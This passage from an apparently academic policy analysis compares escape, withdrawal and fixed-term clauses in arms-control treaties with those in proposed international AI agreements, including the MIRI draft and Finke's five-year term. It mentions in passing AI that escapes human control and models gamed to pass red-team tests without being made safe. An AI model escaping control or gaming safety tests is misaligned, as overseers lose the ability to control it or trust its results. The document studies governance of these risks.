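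The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests", wording that some proposed AI treaties copy. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002, saying that it needed defences against terrorists and hostile states with missiles. Domestic politics also mattered, because George W. Bush's new administration was committed to missile defence. But a right to suspend the treaty for a year or two would not have helped, because the administration wanted to build a permanent system.

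North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires three months' notice of withdrawal. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only one more day had to pass. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The notice period gave diplomats time to bargain in 1993 but did little in 2003. No lobby or election pushed North Korea to withdraw, so the model's account of domestic pressure explains little here.

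Russia's treatment of New START is harder to explain with Rosendorff and Milner's argument. The 2010 treaty limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and let either withdraw on three months' notice. It had no suspension clause, but in February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending its participation, citing American support for Ukraine. It stopped sharing data and refused inspections, but said it would respect the limit on warheads. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

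Russia wanted an option between compliance and withdrawal, and the treaty did not offer one. Demand for suspension therefore exists in arms control too, though here it came from a war rather than a domestic lobby. The parties had not agreed on what a party must give up to suspend or how either side could return to compliance, so the United States had to choose its own response.

A rival explanation for the missing clauses is that a short lapse in arms control can do lasting harm. An exporter may recover after a year of high tariffs, but a state that spends a year making plutonium or testing a weapon keeps the material and the knowledge. In the model, both countries return to the same position after an escape. If one instead keeps a military advantage, its partner will tolerate the escape only when the penalty removes or offsets that advantage. That penalty may well exceed the critical penalty,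 K, in which case no escape clause would work.

This explanation fits the NPT better than the explanation that domestic shocks are weak. It applies less well to inspections and data exchanges, which states can pause without gaining a weapon. Russia and the United States paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and neither treated this as a breach. But the inspections never resumed, so even a harmless pause needs a date or condition for ending it.

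### Learning from a fixed term

For states that mainly want to find out how an agreement will work, a limited term followed by renegotiation is more suitable than suspension or withdrawal. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models states that are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains and that learn from experience. The more uncertain they are, the more they gain from a limited term with renegotiation. But other events also affect the results, which Koremenos calls noise. If there is too much noise, states cannot tell what the agreement itself has done, and renegotiation is worth less.

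Koremenos used the NPT as a case study. Its negotiators could not know how the treaty would affect countries that gave up nuclear weapons but wanted a civil nuclear industry, so they set an initial term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent. The fixed term helped produce a lasting commitment, though North Korea still left in 2003.

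Withdrawal terms also vary with the problem a treaty addresses. Koremenos and Nau (2010), whose work Helfer summarises, studied a random sample of 142 treaties and found a withdrawal clause in 60 percent. Human rights agreements almost always had one, while more than half of the security agreements did not. Notice periods were longer where states were tempted to cheat on one another, giving the remaining members more time to respond. Treaties more often made members wait longer after joining before they could leave where governments mainly needed to bind themselves or their successors.

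Treaties that states have strong reasons to cheat on tend to require longer notice of withdrawal. States have strong reasons to cheat on nuclear treaties, yet the NPT and New START required less notice than most treaties do. Governments probably insisted on a quick exit because they feared being bound while a rival armed, even though short notice also gives them less time to react when the rival leaves first.

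## How proposed AI agreements handle change and exit

Proposals for AI agreements borrow withdrawal rights, review conferences and expiry dates from earlier treaties. None appears to apply Rosendorff and Milner's model, though several cite related work. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, cite the Rational Design project for the finding that uncertainty is associated with more centralised institutions, and for the idea that linking issues can change governments' willingness to cooperate. They also recommend periodic renegotiation and expiry dates, drawing instead on research into how law lags behind technology. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, study a body that China proposed in 2025. They use Rational Design's ideas about membership, and score fifteen AI institutions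 and instruments on whether they have a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, but not on flexibility. Dalton's *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) draws on theories of rational design to argue for narrow agreements on separate problems, such as autonomous weapons.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives exit the most attention. It cites Koremenos and Nau on how withdrawal rights encourage states to join, and uses their data to compare notice periods.

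### Why a fixed compute limit ages

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. It relies on compute thresholds, which limit the number of calculations used to train an AI model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, whereas inspectors can count calculations in advance.

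A compute threshold weakens over time because better algorithms produce the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the number needed falls to a third each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a fixed threshold permits the equivalent of 216 times as much training after three years (6 × 6 × 6). The table applies both rates to the MIRI draft, which bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and leaves those below 10²² unmonitored. Each entry gives the number of operations that the algorithms available at signing would need to match a run at the threshold.

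| Years after signing | Ban at 10²⁴, threefold gain | Ban at 10²⁴, sixfold gain | Monitoring from 10²², sixfold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²² |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |

At the faster rate, a developer could within three years secretly train a model that would have required a banned run when the agreement began. The largest permitted runs could also match two near-frontier models of 2025, the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, within a year at the sixfold rate and within two years at the threefold rate. Scher and colleagues estimate that training these models took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations, respectively.

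These projections assume that progress is steady and applies equally to small and large training runs, but neither assumption is certain. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite one estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2. A jump of that size could easily happen between reviews held every few years.

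### The MIRI draft

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents a draft as one example of an international agreement to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI). The draft defines ASI as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China, and it has no expiry date. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a related version with different governing bodies.

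Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list. The upper limit is deliberately set below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, to leave some room for algorithms to improve.

The draft also restricts research, because its limits would otherwise quickly become outdated. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips. A technical body sorts this research into banned and monitored categories. Scher and colleagues do not expect the ban to work perfectly, so they would also have the technical body test newly trained models to find out how much progress has occurred despite it.

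When the tests reveal progress, the technical body can propose new thresholds. If waiting would pose a security risk, its director can immediately change the thresholds, the boundaries of restricted research, and the size at which chip clusters need monitoring. These changes lapse after thirty days unless the agreement's Executive Council approves them. The Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto.

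Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules. It stops either country from raising the threshold alone, but as algorithms improve, an unchanged threshold permits more capable AI each year, and either country can veto lowering it. If the threshold instead fell on a fixed schedule unless both countries agreed to hold it, a veto by either one would keep it falling.

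The Council can also amend the main text by consensus. Other members may suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they do not vote on or ratify amendments. Two governments could therefore rewrite the duties of every other member, and a member that objected could only leave.

A member that wants to leave must meet the ABM Treaty's test of "extraordinary events" and give twelve months' notice. During that year it must surrender or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025). After it leaves, other states may still use sabotage or military force if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond past withdrawal clauses, but they fear that if one country left to race for superintelligence,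 others would follow.

A government that wanted to race would have little reason to give a year's notice and surrender its chips when it could keep them and break the agreement. The exit terms deter such a government only if it fears how others would respond, and threats of force are least credible against the United States and China, whose departure would do the most damage.

The nearest thing to an escape clause in the draft is the technical body's power to authorise exceptions for activities such as safety tests, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. These exceptions can include training runs above the ban's threshold. A state needs permission for an exception but pays nothing for it. The exceptions let harmless projects continue, but they would not help a government whose reasons for breaking the rules have suddenly grown stronger.

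### Finke's fixed term

Finke focuses mainly on how an AI agreement should end. Finke reviews treaties from the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement on climate change and finds none that lists specific conditions for ending the treaty altogether. The treaties mostly set rules for a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its aim.

Finke's paper assumes that China and the NATO countries agree to a compute limit, that some capable states stay outside, and that no signatory can remotely switch off another's chips. Reputation is then the main reason to comply. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation drafts conditions for relaxing the limits. These must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two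 years or end it.

This reverses the order of the ozone treaties, in which states first agreed to study the problem and later accepted binding limits. Finke argues that AI moves too fast for that, so the limits must apply from the start. Waiting to write the conditions for relaxing them also lets the parties see how safety research progresses under the limits, which is the advantage Koremenos found in fixed-term treaties.

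Good conditions for lifting the limits will be hard to write. An expert council might judge that the danger has passed, but governments could disagree with it about which risks matter. The condition could instead be that a capable model produces no harmful output when paid testers try to provoke it, but AI companies would have an incentive to pass the test without making their models safe. If the condition were an absence of AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose.

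If the parties deadlock, the MIRI draft's limits stay in force, but Finke's agreement ends because extending it requires the parties' consent. A state that wants to resume AI development can therefore refuse to extend Finke's agreement and wait for it to expire. Finke recognises that companies confident that the agreement will expire would spend its final years preparing for that, and suggests that the limits might have to cover those preparations too.

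Finke also allows withdrawal after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which an outsider that had been well behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice as soon as work began would be free to train when the outsider's site was ready. In Koremenos and Nau's data on 86 agreements, four months' notice is at the 28th percentile.

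The calculation allows no time for a government to discover the construction or decide how to respond. It also considers only the state that leaves. If that state were the United States or China, four months would be very little time for the remaining members. Finke adds that the figure would need revising if construction became faster or if monitoring let signatories foresee an outsider's progress.

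Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no one outside the agreement could develop frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. The naval treaty is weak support for this because, by Finke's own account, any party could end it on two years' notice after a minimum term of about 14 years, and Japan did. It is a better precedent for a fixed period with no exit, such as a five-year term without a withdrawal clause. Even without a capable outsider, a signatory could have reason to leave if it discovered that another signatory was cheating.

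### Frameworks and conditional pauses

Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue that proposals for AI treaties have neglected the framework convention, which was used for the ozone treaties. It lets states start cooperating before they know which rules they need. But adding those rules later can take so long that a compute threshold could be obsolete before it enters into force. Cihon and colleagues point out that the Kyoto Protocol, which added emissions targets to the climate convention, took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force.

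*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would authorize its institutions to pause AI development when the risks are too great, and that could be adapted to new research. Unlike an escape clause, this conditional pause would tighten the rules in an emergency. It would therefore help address unexpected danger, but would not help a government that can no longer bear the restrictions.

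### Testing the escape-clause model on AI

Together, these proposals offer exit, expiry, rule updates and pauses, but none gives a party the right to suspend a duty temporarily in return for an agreed penalty. Whether an AI agreement could include such a right depends on how well the 2001 model's assumptions hold for AI.

In the model, each shock soon passes. Some pressures on an AI agreement could be temporary, such as an election or a wave of cyberattacks that better AI could help to stop. But many of the most likely shocks would last. An outsider that catches up can't be expected to fall behind again soon, and nobody can withdraw a published algorithm. New rules or exit would suit such lasting changes better than repeated use of an escape clause.

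As in arms control, a short lapse could also do lasting harm, because a state that trains a powerful AI model can keep it, copy it and use it to build others. Scher and colleagues warn that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as new training, which is harder to monitor. In the earlier worked example with a penalty of 2, each state gained 4.3 a period from keeping the agreement. If a rival's new AI model caused a state a larger loss than that in every later period, and the state could avoid the loss only by training its own, the state would do better to abandon the agreement. Suspensions with no lasting effect, such as a short delay in inspections, fit the escape-clause model better, provided that nobody uses the gap to train in secret.

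Some of the sacrifices a state could make in return for using an escape clause would be easy to see. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents from their size and power use, so a state could switch one off under inspection. But this would be a real sacrifice only if the state had no hidden chips to use instead. Inspectors would also have to check that the state did no more during its escape than the clause allowed.

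A fatal lapse is the hardest possibility to fit into the model, which relies on the prospect of future cooperation to make states accept a penalty for using an escape clause. If an escape led to a superintelligence that destroyed humanity, there would be no later period in which to impose a penalty or retaliate. Scher and colleagues therefore insist that nobody can be allowed to create superintelligence even once. That rules out an escape clause for any activity that might produce it, but the ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, which is meant to be well below that point. A training run slightly above this limit, using known methods, would repeat what companies have already done. An escape clause could allow runs within this safety margin, though nobody knows exactly how wide it is, and better algorithms narrow it.

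### Costly exit or room to bend

These differences strengthen the case for making an AI agreement hard to leave. A state that leaves may gain a lasting lead, its rivals may leave too, and the damage may be irreversible. An easy exit would also make other members reluctant to give up their own AI programmes.

Supporters of flexible agreements argue that governments break treaties that are too rigid, or never sign them. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI's risks and benefits faster than they do in most other fields, and warns that they are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little autonomy. Cihon and colleagues fear that a central AI institution "might break before it bends".

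The 2001 model supports part of this reply. If the penalty for exit exceeds what the agreement is worth to a state, the state will breach the agreement instead of complying, unless other states can enforce the penalty. But agreements can give governments flexibility in several ways. A government that fears a threshold will prove badly chosen may sign if there is a reliable way to update it. Only a government that expects brief periods of intense pressure has a particular reason to want an escape clause.

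### What a priced clause might look like

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any published proposal. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and a government under heavy cyberattack wants a stronger model to find and fix flaws in its software.

- After notifying the other parties, but without needing their permission, it may train one model with up to 2 × 10²⁴ operations, using only approved techniques.
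- Inspectors monitor the run. The model stays in a supervised data centre, which deletes it after six months.
- The government switches off a tenth of its declared AI chips for those six months.
- It may not use the clause again for three years.
- The clause does not permit banned research.

The number of chips a country must switch off depends on its total stock because the run itself would be small. A thousand H100s working at half their peak speed could finish it in about seven weeks, while the largest data centres have the equivalent of more than 100,000. Switching off only as many chips as the run used would barely affect a major power. Idle chips also slow the country's other AI work, which offsets some of the advantage it gains. The three-year wait is meant to discourage false claims of emergency, as in Bagwell and Staiger's model.

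Even this limited clause has serious weaknesses. Inspectors could not be sure that they had deleted every copy of the model, and the government would keep whatever it had learned from using it. As algorithms improved, the permitted 2 × 10²⁴ operations would produce a more capable model each year, so the allowance would have to shrink. Nobody knows whether a tenth of its chips is the right amount for a country to lose. The United States and China might value that loss very differently, and a loss that one would accept only in an emergency might not stop the other from using the clause whenever it could.
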